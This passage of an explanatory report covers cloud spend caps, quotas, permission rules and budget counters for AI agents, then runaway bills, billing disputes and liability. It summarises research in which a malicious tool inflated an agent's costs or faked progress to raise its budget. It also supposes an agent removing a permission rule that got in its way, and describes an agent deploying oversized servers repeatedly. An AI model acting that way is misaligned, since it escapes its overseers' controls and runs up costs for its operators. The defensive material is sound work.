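| Budget alert | Nothing by itself | Hours to a day later on AWS | Everything, until someone acts |
| Provider spend cap | New use of the services it covers | Within minutes for Google's AI services | Requests in progress, existing servers, commitments |
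| Quota | Use above a set quantity or rate | Immediately | Expensive use below that quantity |
| Prepaid credit | Further use once the balance runs out | At zero, or somewhat later | Anything automatic top-ups pay for |
| Permission rule | Forbidden operations or server types | Before the call takes effect | Large numbers of permitted resources |
| Separate account | Use of other teams' keys and resources | Immediately | Any amount of spending inside the account |
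| Automatic expiry | Continuing charges | At the set time | Metered calls and commitments |
| Counter in the agent's software | The agent's next call | Before the call | Stolen keys, other programs, running servers |

### Google Cloud's spend caps

Google Cloud introduced spend caps as a preview on 27 July 2026, according to its *Cloud Billing release notes*. InfoQ's *Google Cloud Spend Caps Reach General Availability with API and Monthly Resets* (2026) reports that they are now generally available and that customers can also manage them through an API.

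Each cap covers one service in one project for one calendar month. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* lists four eligible services: the Gemini API, the Agent Platform, Cloud Run (which runs packaged applications) and Cloud Run functions. BigQuery and ordinary servers aren't on the list, so if an agent rents a GPU server in a capped project, the cap doesn't cover it. A customer can't set one cap across several services or projects, so three projects with a $100 cap on each of the four services could still spend $1,200 a month on them.

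Google emails billing administrators and project owners at 50%, 80% and 100% of the cap. Once the cap takes effect, Google blocks new use of the service but deletes nothing. It still finishes the requests already in progress and charges for them.

Google estimates the cost from list prices, ignoring discounts and credits, so that it can act before the final billing data arrives, which usually takes up to a day and sometimes longer. A customer with a 20% discount and a $500 cap would lose access after spending about $400. At the July launch, Nambi wrote that caps on AI services take effect within minutes. According to the current documentation, they aren't instantaneous, and any service without fast estimates is subject to the normal billing delay.

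The customer pays for any spending past the cap. Google suggests setting the cap slightly below the real limit, but a team worried about theft would need to set it several hundred dollars below.

Existing resources that charge by the hour keep running, so a model left on an Agent Platform endpoint would presumably continue to cost money even though the cap covers the Agent Platform. Charges for commitments also continue, but the block applies even to use that a commitment covers, so a customer can end up paying for capacity it can't use.

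Three ordinary events can weaken a cap:

- **Lifting it.** If someone lifts an active cap by hand, it won't take effect again that month unless they also raise the amount. A developer who lifts a $500 cap on 3 December to finish one job has removed the limit until January.
- **A new month.** Google lifts active caps automatically on the first of the month and resets the count to zero. In the July preview, the block stayed until someone lifted it. If a thief still has the key, or a faulty program is still running, spending now resumes without anyone approving it.
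- **Moving the project.** When a project moves to another billing account, Google deletes its spend cap budgets, and any service they had blocked starts working again.

Approvers should treat a request to do any of this as a request to spend money. The agent's credentials shouldn't include permission to configure caps.

### Gemini's project caps

A project's owner can set a similar limit for the Gemini API by entering a monthly amount on the Spend tab in AI Studio, according to PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs*. Unlike the limit for the account's usage tier, this cap doesn't rise automatically.

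A project can have both an AI Studio cap and a Google Cloud cap. According to Google Cloud, the cap that receives the cost data first takes effect first and blocks Gemini for the whole project. Only the AI Studio cap stays in place if the project moves to another billing account.

### AWS Budgets

Most AWS customers rely on AWS Budgets, which compares spending with a target and sends alerts. AWS updates the figures up to three times a day, usually 8 to 12 hours apart, and guarantees only that the underlying billing data refreshes at least once a day. AWS warns that customers may go over budget before an alert arrives. Twelve hours of charges at the rate of the Gemini theft would have cost more than $20,000.

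Customers can also ask for an alert when AWS forecasts that they will exceed the budget. This can warn them of a gradual increase, but a forecast based on yesterday's bill can't account for a loop that started this morning.

A budget can also trigger an action. In AWS's example, reaching 80% of the budget applies a rule that prevents the account from creating more resources. This is better than an email that arrives when everyone is asleep, but it relies on the same delayed data. Servers that are already running continue to incur charges, and so do metered calls unless the rule also blocks them. AWS also offers Budget Controls for AWS, an open-source package for new customers that can send alerts, stop resources or delete them when costs reach a threshold.

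Most AWS customers still can't set a hard spending limit, as the consultancy Convective's 4 December 2026 article *How to Cap AWS Spending When AWS Has No Hard Limit* indicates, but AWS has begun to offer one to some customers.

### AWS's new spend limits

AWS announced spend limits on 16 September 2026 and, according to its documentation, has released them to "a limited number of customers". Each limit applies to one project, and a customer can use limits on up to ten. When spending reaches the limit, AWS pauses the whole project and stops its resources, including servers, whereas Google's caps leave servers running.

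AWS describes the limit as the most a customer will pay for the project each month before tax, and its rules for restarting a paused project mention use that it did not charge for. AWS therefore appears not to charge for use above the limit, which would be a major advantage over Google's caps, though AWS doesn't document how quickly the pause takes effect.

The smallest limit allowed is $20 or AWS's estimate of the project's spending, whichever is higher. If the previous month's spending was high, that becomes the minimum, so a team that wants a limit because an agent overspent in November may be unable to set a low one in December. It makes sense to set the limit before giving an agent access.

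Customers can turn on three earlier measures. AWS can block new resources about seven days before it expects the project to reach its limit, pause idle resources at about five days, and pause the most expensive ones at about four. These measures suit a bill that grows gradually, but at $1,715 an hour, a project would go from zero to a $500 limit in less than 18 minutes.

Pausing a project can destroy parts of it. If a server is among the most expensive resources, AWS saves copies of its disks and then terminates it. For a customised model on reserved capacity in Bedrock, AWS deletes both the capacity and the model's weights, so the customer has to train the model again. If the owner of a paused project does nothing for 90 days, AWS permanently deletes the project's data. Someone therefore has to read the emails, and the project should not hold the only copy of anything important.

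### AWS limits that check before spending

On 1 December 2026, AWS announced dollar limits in Amazon Bedrock Gateway, through which companies manage their employees' use of AI models. Administrators choose which models each user or group may use and how much they may spend (Kelly, 2026, *AWS eyes AI cost savings with new cost controls*). A research team could have a higher limit than the accounting department.

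AWS's Chinese-language press release, *Amazon Bedrock新增成本控制与智能路由功能*, adds that the gateway enforces budgets before a request reaches the model. If its count is up to date, overshoot should be small. But the ITPro report describes blocking as an option administrators can choose when a limit is reached, so a team should check that it has turned blocking on. It should also check whether its keys work without the gateway, because if they do, a thief could bypass the limit. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* describes the dollar limits and separate identities for individual agents as preview features.

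An older AWS spending limit is an exact cap. *Amazon Braket introduces spending limits feature for quantum processing units* (2025) describes a cap for each quantum computer a customer rents time on. AWS checks each task before creating it and rejects any that would exceed the remaining budget. It can do this because the request determines the task's price. A check at launch can't be as exact for a server, because the server's price depends on when someone deletes it.

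### Azure

As of 2025, Microsoft Azure subscriptions that came with free credit had a spending limit equal to the credit, and Azure disabled their resources when the credit ran out. Customers could remove that limit but couldn't change its amount. Ordinary pay-as-you-go subscriptions had no such limit. Their budgets sent alerts and could start a script the customer had written, but didn't stop spending by themselves. Cost data usually took 8 to 24 hours to arrive.

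AWS and Google introduced caps in 2026, so Azure customers should check whether Microsoft has too. Until they confirm that it has, they should treat an Azure budget as only an alert.

### Alerting on creation

An alert on the creation of a resource is faster than a spending alert because it depends only on the activity log, which takes minutes on AWS, and not on the provider calculating a cost.

If an agent launches the eight-GPU server by mistake, the log entry can trigger an alert, and the mistake costs about $9 if someone responds within ten minutes. If the team first learns of it from the next day's billing data, it costs about $1,321. The creation alert also doesn't depend on spending reaching a threshold, whereas a $500 budget alert wouldn't go off until the server had run for nine hours, even if billing data were instantaneous.

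Alerts are better reserved for events that should almost never happen, such as the creation of a GPU server, a new access key, or any resource in a region the team doesn't use. An alert for every new resource would soon be as easy to ignore as an approval prompt for every call. The alert rule can also start a program that stops a GPU server without waiting for a person.

Creation alerts are less useful for metered calls, which don't create lasting resources. The team can instead watch the number of requests or tokens per minute, which providers usually report long before the cost. Google also has early anomaly alerts, which cover the same four services as its spend caps and don't require the customer to choose a threshold. Nambi explains that they compare early estimates of a project's daily cost with its past pattern and list the three items that contributed most to a rise.

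Commitments are the exception, because even an immediate alert comes too late. Once a Shield Advanced subscription appears in the log, the organisation already owes $36,000, so only a rule that blocks the call can prevent the charge.

### Quotas and permission rules

A quota limits how fast an account can spend. BigQuery's default quota of 200 tebibytes a day allows $1,250 of queries daily, and lowering a project's quota to one tebibyte a day reduces that to $6.25. Even if nobody looked at the bill for 30 days, the queries would cost less than $190.

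Quotas would also have helped the operator of the DN42 agent, whose template specified five servers with 48 processors each. With a quota of 96 processors, AWS would have run at most two servers, for a total of $4.31 an hour, and refused all the duplicates. But AWS applies these quotas separately in each region, so a quota of 32 processors allows 640 in an account that can use twenty regions. The team should also block access to the regions it doesn't need.

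Many default quotas exist to protect the provider's capacity and are far higher than a small team needs. They also don't depend on price, so a limit of 1,000 requests a minute applies equally to cheap answers and expensive long videos.

Permission rules can exclude the expensive options. On AWS, this part of a policy forbids launching any server type except two small ones:

```
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
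  "Action": "ec2:RunInstances",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:ec2:*:*:instance/*",
  "Condition": {
    "StringNotEquals": {
      "ec2:InstanceType": ["t4g.small", "m8g.medium"]
    }
  }
}
```

The provider checks the rule when it receives the call, so the rule still applies however the agent worded its request and whatever the approver clicked. `CreateSubscription` has no parameters to restrict, so the rule has to forbid the whole operation.

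Listing the operations an agent may use is safer than listing the ones it may not. AWS has more than 15,000 operations and keeps adding more, and nobody will think of every one that costs money. The policy above also covers only one way to rent a machine. Deploying a model endpoint on AWS rents machines through different operations, which need their own rule.

Permission rules can restrict the type of server an agent launches without limiting the number. An agent restricted to small servers could still launch 500 of them, so the rule needs a quota alongside it. The agent must also be unable to edit its own permissions, or it could remove the rule when it got in the way of the task.

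### Separate accounts and automatic expiry

Giving agents their own cloud account, or their own project on Google Cloud, makes other spending limits much easier to set. It doesn't limit spending by itself, since the same company still pays the bill. But a budget for the account measures only what the agents spend, a strict quota can't stop the company's website from growing, and a forgotten key from an old project can't be used to access a new service.

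Giving agents their own account also makes automatic deletion safer. In a shared account, a script that deletes old servers might delete someone's database. In an account that only agents use, the team can require an expiry date label on every resource and run a nightly job that deletes anything expired or unlabeled. The job has to run outside the agent, and it should cover disks, snapshots and reserved addresses as well as servers.

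An expiry time limits how many hours a server can run, so the most it can cost is its hourly rate times those hours. Expiry doesn't limit the cost of metered calls.

### Four limits inside the agent's software

Limits inside the agent's own software can act sooner than any provider's cap, because the software can apply them before it makes a call. Zhang and colleagues, who used a malicious tool to inflate the bill in their attacks, tested four such limits. The software checks the limits before each call to the model and ends the session if one has been exceeded. The table gives the middle of the three settings they tried.

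| What the software limits | Middle setting |
|---|---|
| Size of the input | 20,000 tokens in one call, or 50,000 in a session |
| Growth between calls | 10,000 tokens, or three times the first call's input if the growth is above 2,000 tokens |
| Repeated tool use | 5 turns in a row, 3 calls per turn, or 15 calls in total |
| Total cost | 10 cents |

The researchers replayed 41 recorded attacks against each of the three settings, and the limits stopped every one. Because a recording can't adapt to a defence, they also constructed seven sessions, most of them designed to avoid the growth limit. Other limits stopped those sessions. The most expensive cost 10.5 cents, slightly over the spending limit, because the software checks the total only between calls. In 25 live attacks, the limits ended 23 sessions, and a provider's own restriction on message size ended the other two.

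The growth limit triggered first in 40 of the 41 recorded attacks. It gave a false alarm in 2 of 1,050 ordinary sessions (0.19%). Both sessions began with very little text, so even modest growth was large by comparison.

A much simpler rule, a fixed ceiling of 20,000 tokens, also stopped all six types of attack and gave no false alarms in the same 1,050 sessions. It acted later, after about 26% of the attack's cost had been incurred, compared with about 5% for a slightly adjusted version of the growth limit. The ceiling is a reasonable start for a team that wants something it can build in an afternoon.

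The low false-alarm rate applies only to the growth limit. The limit on repeated tool use interrupted all 60 legitimate tasks that needed 8 to 12 steps, always at the sixth turn. When the researchers changed it to act only if the input was also growing suspiciously, it interrupted none, though the 10-cent limit still stopped seven.

These settings are far too low for many real agents. The 50-call run described earlier, which starts with 5,000 tokens and adds 2,000 at each step, would exceed the limit of 20,000 tokens per call on its ninth call. The researchers advise setting thresholds for each use rather than copying theirs. A team could take the highest figures from a few weeks of normal sessions and set its limits somewhat above them.

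### Releasing money as the work progresses

The last of these tests is the comparison described earlier, in which an agent completed 22 of 24 tasks with a growing budget and 13 with a fixed budget of 10 cents. The growing budget rose to 13 and then 16 cents as the agent reached set milestones. The software checked the milestones itself and ignored what the model or its tools reported about their progress. Otherwise, a malicious tool could have raised the budget just by reporting progress.

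The growing budget cost more per session, averaging 11.3 cents against 9.9 cents for the fixed limit. But the fixed limit wasted money on tasks it then cut off. Total spending per completed task was about 12 cents under the growing budget and 18 cents under the fixed limit.

The experiment did not test a fixed limit of 16 cents for comparison, and it used one small model, Mistral Small 4, with the other three limits turned off. Progress is also easiest to check when a program can detect it, for example by counting the files an agent has converted. If an agent is investigating why sales fell, there is nothing similar to count, and a person may have to decide whether to let it spend more.

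### How common such limits are

Zhang and colleagues also searched 3,830 public repositories of MCP servers and related connection code. Only 71 (1.9%) contained anything that looked like one of the four kinds of limit, and none had all four.

This is weaker evidence of neglect than it sounds, because most of the code the researchers searched belongs to the tools that agents call. The researchers argue that the limits belong in the agent's software, since only that software has access to the task's budget. Still, the search shows that someone who connects an agent to a public MCP server shouldn't expect the server to limit costs.

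### A counter that several agents can share

The simplest of these limits is a running total. In *Token Budgets*, Khan compared a four-line Python counter with a more elaborate budget library. For a single agent, they did equally well, and neither exceeded its limit in 30 runs.

A simple spending counter can fail when several agents use it at once. Suppose a task has spent $9.50 of its $10 limit. Ten helper agents check the counter at the same moment, each sees 50 cents left, and each makes a 40-cent call. The total reaches $13.50. When Khan reproduced this fault, agents sharing a budget without any protection exceeded the limit in all 30 runs.

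The remedy is a lock, which lets only one agent use the counter at a time. The check and the deduction then happen as one step:

```
with lock:
    if committed + estimate > limit:
        raise BudgetExceeded
    committed += estimate

result = call_model(request)

with lock:
    committed += actual_cost(result) - estimate
```

The first block reserves the estimated cost or rejects the call, and the last block replaces the estimate with the real cost. In the example, the first helper would reserve 40 cents and the other nine would get an error. Khan's locked version stayed within the limit in all 30 runs.

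Khan's own library, written in the programming language Rust, did no better than the locked counter. But its compiler rejects a program in which two agents could spend the same money, so a programmer can't forget the lock. However, none of the 21 projects in Khan's catalogue is written in Rust, so most teams will have to remember to add the lock themselves.

An ordinary lock works only within one running program, so agents on different machines need a shared database that can check the remaining budget and deduct from it in one operation. The total also has to survive a restart, or an agent that crashes and starts again gets a fresh budget. The total is only as accurate as the usage figures the provider returns, and Khan notes that these can be missing when the software cancels an answer partway through.

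### The case against hard caps

Hard caps can take down a live service, which is the usual objection to them. If a newspaper article doubles an online shop's traffic, a cap could take the shop offline on its busiest day of the year. AWS seems to share this concern. It calls reaching a limit "a disruptive experience" in its documentation, recommends spend limits mainly for experiments and learning, and sets the minimum limit high enough that normal variation is unlikely to trigger it.

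As with limits on scaling, attackers could also use a cap to take a service offline.

Willison (2026), in *We're going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything*, replies that most businesses and individuals would prefer errors to a surprise bill of more than $10,000. He argues that providers should turn caps on by default and let customers remove them by ticking a clearly worded box. A business that can't tolerate an interruption could then accept the risk of a large bill, while a beginner who had never heard of runaway bills would have some protection.

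Supporters made similar arguments before either company offered a general cap. *The Sky's the Limit* (2023) listed predictable costs, fewer surprises and protection against abuse among the advantages of an AWS limit. One disadvantage it listed was that AWS might lose revenue, which gives AWS a reason to hesitate but doesn't give its customers one.

A business can compare what it would lose per hour if a spending cap shut down its service with what a runaway program could spend per hour without one. If an outage would cost a shop $500 an hour and a runaway program could spend $1,715, a cap is worth having, provided it is high enough that ordinary busy days don't trigger it. A shop that earns $20,000 an hour should probably rely on quotas, fast alerts and someone on call instead of a cap.

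The objection matters little for agents that have their own account, because no customer depends on anything in it. But a cap can cause problems when an agent shares a project with a live service. For example, a Cloud Run cap meant to restrain the agent would also take down a website that runs on Cloud Run in the same project, possibly for the rest of the month.

### A setup for a small team

Suppose a team of three can afford to spend $500 a month on its agents, mistakes included. It could build the following layers, most of which take less than a day to set up:

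1. Give the agents their own cloud account or project, with new keys and no live services.
2. Allow only the services they need, in one region, with a few small server types. Forbid commitments, domain purchases, and changes to permissions, billing settings or caps.
3. Lower the quotas, for example to 32 processors and one tebibyte of BigQuery data a day.
4. Set the provider's spend cap for AI models at $200 a month. If the provider has no cap, buy prepaid credit and leave automatic top-ups off.
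5. Put a locked counter in the agents' software, with a limit for each task and another for each day.
6. Run a nightly job, outside the agents, that deletes every resource without a current expiry date.
7. Send an alert to the whole team when anyone creates a new key or tries to launch a forbidden server type, and another when total spending reaches $50.

The team should then check that the limits work. On AWS, a `DryRun` request for a GPU server made with the agent's credentials should fail. To test the counter, the team can set its limit to one cent and confirm that the next call returns an error.

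The slow limits are more useful once the fast ones are in place. At the m8g.8xlarge price of $1.4362 an hour for 32 processors, the quota limits the servers' cost to about $34 a day. Spending would pass $50 on the second day. Even with billing data a day old, the alert would arrive on the third day, when the servers would have cost about $100.

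## Stopping the charges and settling who pays

When an alert or an unexpected card charge shows that the limits have failed, the natural reaction is to look for the cause. This can be expensive. In the five minutes that Rod Danan spent looking, according to Johnson, Google charged him another $5,000. It is better to cut off the spending first and investigate afterwards:

1. Stop the agent, its helper agents and any scheduler that would restart them.
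2. Disable the agent's credentials.
3. Stop everything it created, in every region. Delete each item once someone has confirmed that nobody needs it.
4. Turn off automatic renewals and top-ups, and ask about returning any commitment.
5. Save the logs.
6. Open a billing case with the provider.

If two people are available, one can save the logs and open the case while the other works through the resources.

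### Why stopping the agent isn't enough

The DN42 agent's five planned servers cost about $258 a day whether or not the agent was running. Stopping an agent can make such charges last longer if nobody else was going to delete the servers. It also doesn't stop a thief who has copied the agent's key from using it.

The owner should disable the agent's credentials before deleting anything, because anyone who still has them can recreate what was deleted. On AWS, disabling a key may not be enough. Programs can exchange a key for temporary credentials, which keep working until they expire, so the owner should also add a rule that denies every request from the agent's identity. The person cleaning up needs separate administrator credentials.

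If nobody can tell which key is responsible, the owner can disable the expensive service, such as the Gemini API, for the whole project. This breaks any legitimate program that uses Gemini but leaves the project's other services running.

Some resources come back after deletion. If someone terminates a server in an Auto Scaling group, AWS launches a replacement, so the owner has to delete the group or set its size to zero. If the agent used a template, deleting the resulting stack removes most of its resources. An agent that applied the template several times may have left several stacks.

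The agent's list of resources may be incomplete because a retry can create a server the agent never recorded. The provider's activity log is more reliable. AWS's standard event history covers one region at a time, so the owner has to check each region the agent could have used.

The bill may keep rising after all this, because charges for earlier use are still arriving. TechRadar describes a developer who revoked a stolen key within minutes of a billing alert, but Google's billing data lagged behind use, and the bill came to about $15,000. To check whether the spending has stopped, the owner should look at the number of requests and running servers instead of the cost.

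AWS's event history goes back only 90 days, and a billing dispute can last much longer, so the owner should export that history. The agent's record of its calls and a snapshot of any server whose disk holds logs are also worth saving.

### What a total shutdown destroys

Google Cloud also lets a customer disable billing for a whole project. This stops all the project's services, including those within a free allowance, and Google warns that it may delete resources permanently. Turning billing back on doesn't guarantee that they will return. The customer still owes for earlier use, including charges that haven't yet appeared. The loss may be acceptable if the project contains only an agent's experiments, but losing a customer database could cost more than the charges the customer is trying to stop.

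Closing the billing account can also make charges harder to dispute. DECO PROteste, a Portuguese consumer organisation, published a complaint from a Google customer who closed a billing account to prevent unauthorised charges and immediately began getting permission errors in Google's console. The customer also said that a support representative offered a €4.48 credit by chat but never sent the promised transcript or follow-up email. A missing record like that could matter much more in a $20,000 dispute. Customers should download their invoices and usage records before closing anything, and ask for any offer in writing.

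Closing an AWS account stops most new charges but doesn't cancel commitments such as savings plans. AWS permanently deletes the account's contents after 90 days.

### Telling a real charge from a false one

Sometimes an alarming figure is wrong. On the evening of 16 July 2026, Pacific time, AWS began showing customers false estimates of their bills. The Stack (2026) reports that some exceeded a quadrillion dollars. Those were obviously errors, but other companies saw sharp but believable increases.

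According to AWS's explanation, quoted by The Stack, a configuration change had stopped the billing system from updating the data it uses to convert units. The system then calculated inflated costs, which set off false budget and anomaly alerts. AWS's internal alarms detected the problem within eight minutes but didn't stop the calculations or notify an engineer. Engineers learned of it from customers more than four and a half hours later.

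The company's public status page was even slower. IsDown's *Inaccurate Estimated Billing Data* (2026), a copy of the status updates, shows that AWS posted the first one almost six hours after the false figures appeared. AWS stopped showing incorrect estimates on the morning of 18 July and said the error had not affected actual charges.

Checking a second billing tool wouldn't have helped. iTnews' *Shocked AWS customers receive astronomical bill estimates* reports that the problem affected the billing console, AWS's Cost Explorer, and the detailed reports that feed companies' finance systems. Cloudability, an outside cost-tracking service, also had to wait for AWS's corrected data, according to its incident notice *AWS* (2026). Companies that had set AWS to save each report as a new version had to switch their own systems to the corrected one.

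The best check is to compare the charge with the actual resources. The Next Web's *An AWS billing bug sent users estimated charges* quotes a user who received a half-billion-dollar forecast for two S3 buckets holding a few megabytes. At AWS's usual price of about 2.3 cents per gigabyte a month, the buckets would have to hold more than 20 billion gigabytes to cost that much.

The same method works for a believable figure. Two m8g.8xlarge servers running all day should cost about $69. If the console shows $4,000 for servers, the owner should check the activity log for other servers, including in regions the team doesn't use. If there are none, the figure is probably wrong.

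While the team checks the figure, it makes sense to take only reversible steps, such as pausing the agent, disabling its key without deleting it, and stopping servers without terminating them. If the figure is false, the team has lost only a few hours of work. The Next Web quoted another user who panicked over the July estimates and destroyed everything in the account.

### Whether false figures could shut down a service

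Software could have done what that user did. AWS's *Configuring budget actions* says a budget can trigger actions on particular servers or databases, either automatically or after someone approves them. An automatic action that relied on the July estimates could have stopped a healthy service. AWS's explanation mentions false alerts but not budget actions, and there seem to be no public reports that the estimates triggered any.

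Requiring approval prevents such a shutdown, but it adds the delay that automatic actions are meant to avoid. A reasonable compromise is to let AWS stop servers automatically in the agents' own account and to require approval in any account that customers depend on.

The spend limits that AWS announced in September didn't exist at the time of the error. AWS describes them as a type of AWS budget, so a similar error might now pause whole projects. After the error, AWS changed its internal alarms to stop the calculations and notify engineers when they detect an anomaly.

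### What customers got back

An actual invoice can be wrong too. In *Following up on closed billing bug thread*, the developer NeroAmy describes a bill of $8,367.11 that Google's support team attributed to a fault in charging for Gemini images. Google credited 90% and called that the maximum for the incident. After almost a year, NeroAmy complained on Google's developer forum. An employee passed the complaint to the billing team, which started a credit for the remaining $838.26.

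The table shows the latest published outcome in this and other cases.

| Case | Amount in dispute | Latest published outcome |
|---|---|---|
| DN42 agent | $6,531.30 | AWS reduced it to $1,894 |
| Gemini image fault | $8,367.11 | 90% credited; Google started a credit for the rest |
| Rod Danan | $10,138 | Reimbursed after press coverage |
| Isuru Fonseka | About $17,000 | Reimbursed after press coverage |
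| Maps key from 2018 | $19,522.33 | Full credit approved but not processed by 10 September 2026 |
| Three developers in Mexico | $82,314.44 | No reduction as of 5 March 2026 |
| Brazilian tyre shop | About $14,000 | Unresolved when posted |
| Gemini user with a revoked key | About $3,700 | Unresolved when posted |

The operator reported the DN42 reduction, according to Logan Kelly. It cut the bill by 71%, but the remaining $1,894 was more than seven times what the five planned servers would have cost for a day.

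Google at first told Danan that it had found no evidence of fraud, and refused a refund. It paid him and Fonseka only after The Register published Johnson's story, and it started the credit for the rest of NeroAmy's bill only after a public complaint. Publicity probably helped in these cases, though Google may have been reviewing them anyway.

A promised refund can also take a long time to arrive. The owner of the 2018 Maps key reports in *Stuck for 60 days with $19,000 bill due to Gemini privilege escalation* that Google approved the full credit on 24 August but, more than two weeks later, still had no date for processing it. The owner had bought Google Cloud through a reseller. Google had already taken the money from the reseller's credit line, so the reseller asked the owner to pay in instalments.

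The developers in the $82,314 case had tried to negotiate but had received no reduction, according to Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026), which seems to be the last public report on the case. One of them had also reported the theft to the FBI, according to Tom's Hardware.

The last two disputes in the table had stalled in customer support. The customer in *Unauthorized Gemini API usage caused $3,700 bill* was still waiting more than ten days after Google promised an answer within 24 hours. The tyre shop's owner in *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini* had gone through three live-chat escalations in five days.

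These cases can't show how often providers give refunds, because they are the ones that became public. Customers who got their money back within a day have little reason to post about it, and others may have paid the bill and said nothing.

Still, the cases suggest that a billing request should state when the unusual use began and ended, which key or resources were involved, what the customer has done to prevent a repeat, and exactly how much the customer is asking for. The customer should also ask whether the provider will refund the card or only credit the account, since a credit is of little use to someone who plans to leave.

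### Freezing the card

Another customer in the thread about the 2018 Maps key had £14,500 of unexpected Gemini charges. Google had taken £8,500 by the time the customer froze the card, and then tried six times in one day to collect another £5,000. The customer asked the bank to reverse the payments, and the bank agreed to part of the claim.

Freezing a card protects the money in the bank but doesn't stop the usage or cancel the debt. Reversing a payment may lead the provider to suspend the account, so a company that depends on the account should usually open a billing case first.

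Some European customers have a stronger claim against the bank. Under EU payment rules, consumers who authorize a seller to take payments without fixing the amount can ask their bank for a refund within eight weeks if a payment is higher than they could reasonably have expected. A $10,000 charge to someone who normally pays $50 would seem to qualify. Banks can exclude business customers by contract, and the provider can still demand payment after a refund.

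### What the contracts say about use of an account

Providers' standard terms generally favour the provider. As of 2025, AWS's customer agreement made customers responsible for all activity under their accounts, authorised or not, unless AWS's breach of the agreement caused it. Google Cloud's terms made customers responsible for any use of their accounts and for keeping their passwords secure. Microsoft's online subscription agreement required customers to keep their credentials confidential and promptly report possible misuse. Large customers may have negotiated different terms.

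Providers often defend this arrangement with the shared responsibility model, in which the provider protects its data centres and software and customers protect their own credentials and settings. Tom's Hardware reports that Google cited this model to the developers in Mexico.

The argument is convincing when a customer has published a secret key by mistake, because the provider couldn't have prevented that. It is much weaker for the old Maps keys, which Google had told customers they could publish. A customer who followed that advice can reasonably say that Google created the risk. But the model only describes who should secure what, and the contract may still require the customer to pay.

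A provider can also accept some of the risk. Weiss (2023), in *Google Cloud says it will reimburse customers up to $1 million*, reported that Google offered to cover the cost of cryptocurrency-mining attacks for customers of its premium security service. The offer didn't cover charges run up by thieves generating text or images with Gemini, so it would not have helped the developers in Mexico.

### When software makes the purchase

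A purchase by the customer's own agent is harder to dispute than one by a thief. Every US state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. Under section 14, two parties' software can form a contract even if no person knew what the software was doing or reviewed the terms. So a customer can't get out of a purchase just by showing that nobody approved it.

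The law's drafters wrote in their official comments that such software is a tool and that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. They also foresaw that software might one day act autonomously, and left courts free to interpret the law accordingly. A court could so treat a modern AI agent differently, but relying on that would be risky for an owner.

The same law lets individuals cancel some transactions they entered by mistake, such as ordering 1,000 items instead of 10, if the seller's system gave them no chance to correct the error. This rule probably doesn't help the owner of an agent, because it covers a person's own error when dealing with someone else's software. The person must also not have benefited from the purchase, which would be hard to show after using a server for a day.

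Theft is different because the law attributes an electronic action to a person only if it was that person's act, and a thief's request isn't the customer's act. So the provider has to rely mainly on its contract, which makes the customer responsible for the account.

The European Union requires its members to allow electronic contracts but has no general rule on who is bound by an AI agent's purchases. That depends on national law, which can lead to a similar result. In 2012, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in a dispute over an online flight booking that a computer-generated statement comes from the person or company using the computer, not from the machine.

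An owner's best argument may be that the provider should have noticed the mistake. Under the United Nations' 2024 model law on automated contracting, a provider can't rely on an action by the owner's software if the owner couldn't reasonably have expected it and the provider knew, or should have known, that. The model law applies only in countries that adopt it. Even there, a provider could reply that it sells thousands of servers to other customers every day, and that five more didn't look like a mistake.

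### Whose mistake the DN42 bill was

The DN42 operator said a refund was due because the agent, not a human, had made the mistake. The operator was partly right about who made the mistake, since the agent chose the oversized servers and deployed its template repeatedly, and nobody has suggested that the operator asked for either.

But the operator made the bill possible by giving the agent the task and an AWS key with full access, as Lan Tian and InfoQ report, and by letting it run for about a day. A narrower key or a low quota would have prevented most of the spending, whatever the agent did.

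Even if the agent was entirely to blame, that alone wouldn't entitle the operator to a refund. AWS supplied the servers under a contract with the operator, not the agent. If a human contractor had ordered the same servers through the operator's account, the operator would probably have had to pay AWS and then try to recover the money from the contractor. The operator can't recover it from an AI agent, which has no money and can't be sued. AWS did reduce the bill, but that doesn't show it accepted the operator's argument, since providers sometimes forgive part of a bill as a goodwill gesture.

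A Canadian tribunal rejected a similar defence in 2024. Air Canada's chatbot had misinformed a passenger about a discounted fare, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. The case concerned bad advice to a customer and doesn't bind courts elsewhere, but a judge might respond similarly to the DN42 operator.

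If a fault in the agent or its model caused the duplicates, the operator could instead claim against the company that supplied it. Such companies' terms usually limit what they will pay, often to about what the customer has paid them. The EU's new product liability rules cover software sold after 9 December 2026, but they don't compensate for purely financial losses such as a cloud bill.

Insurance might eventually fill some of this gap. Fortune (2026) describes the Agentic Risk Standard, a proposal by researchers from Microsoft Research, Columbia University, Google DeepMind and two smaller companies to adapt escrow and insurance to transactions by AI agents. Escrow, in which a third party holds the buyer's money until the seller has done the work, suits a fixed-price job better than a server with no set deletion date. An insurer could cover the server's charges, but would probably want to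 know the most they could reach before setting a premium.
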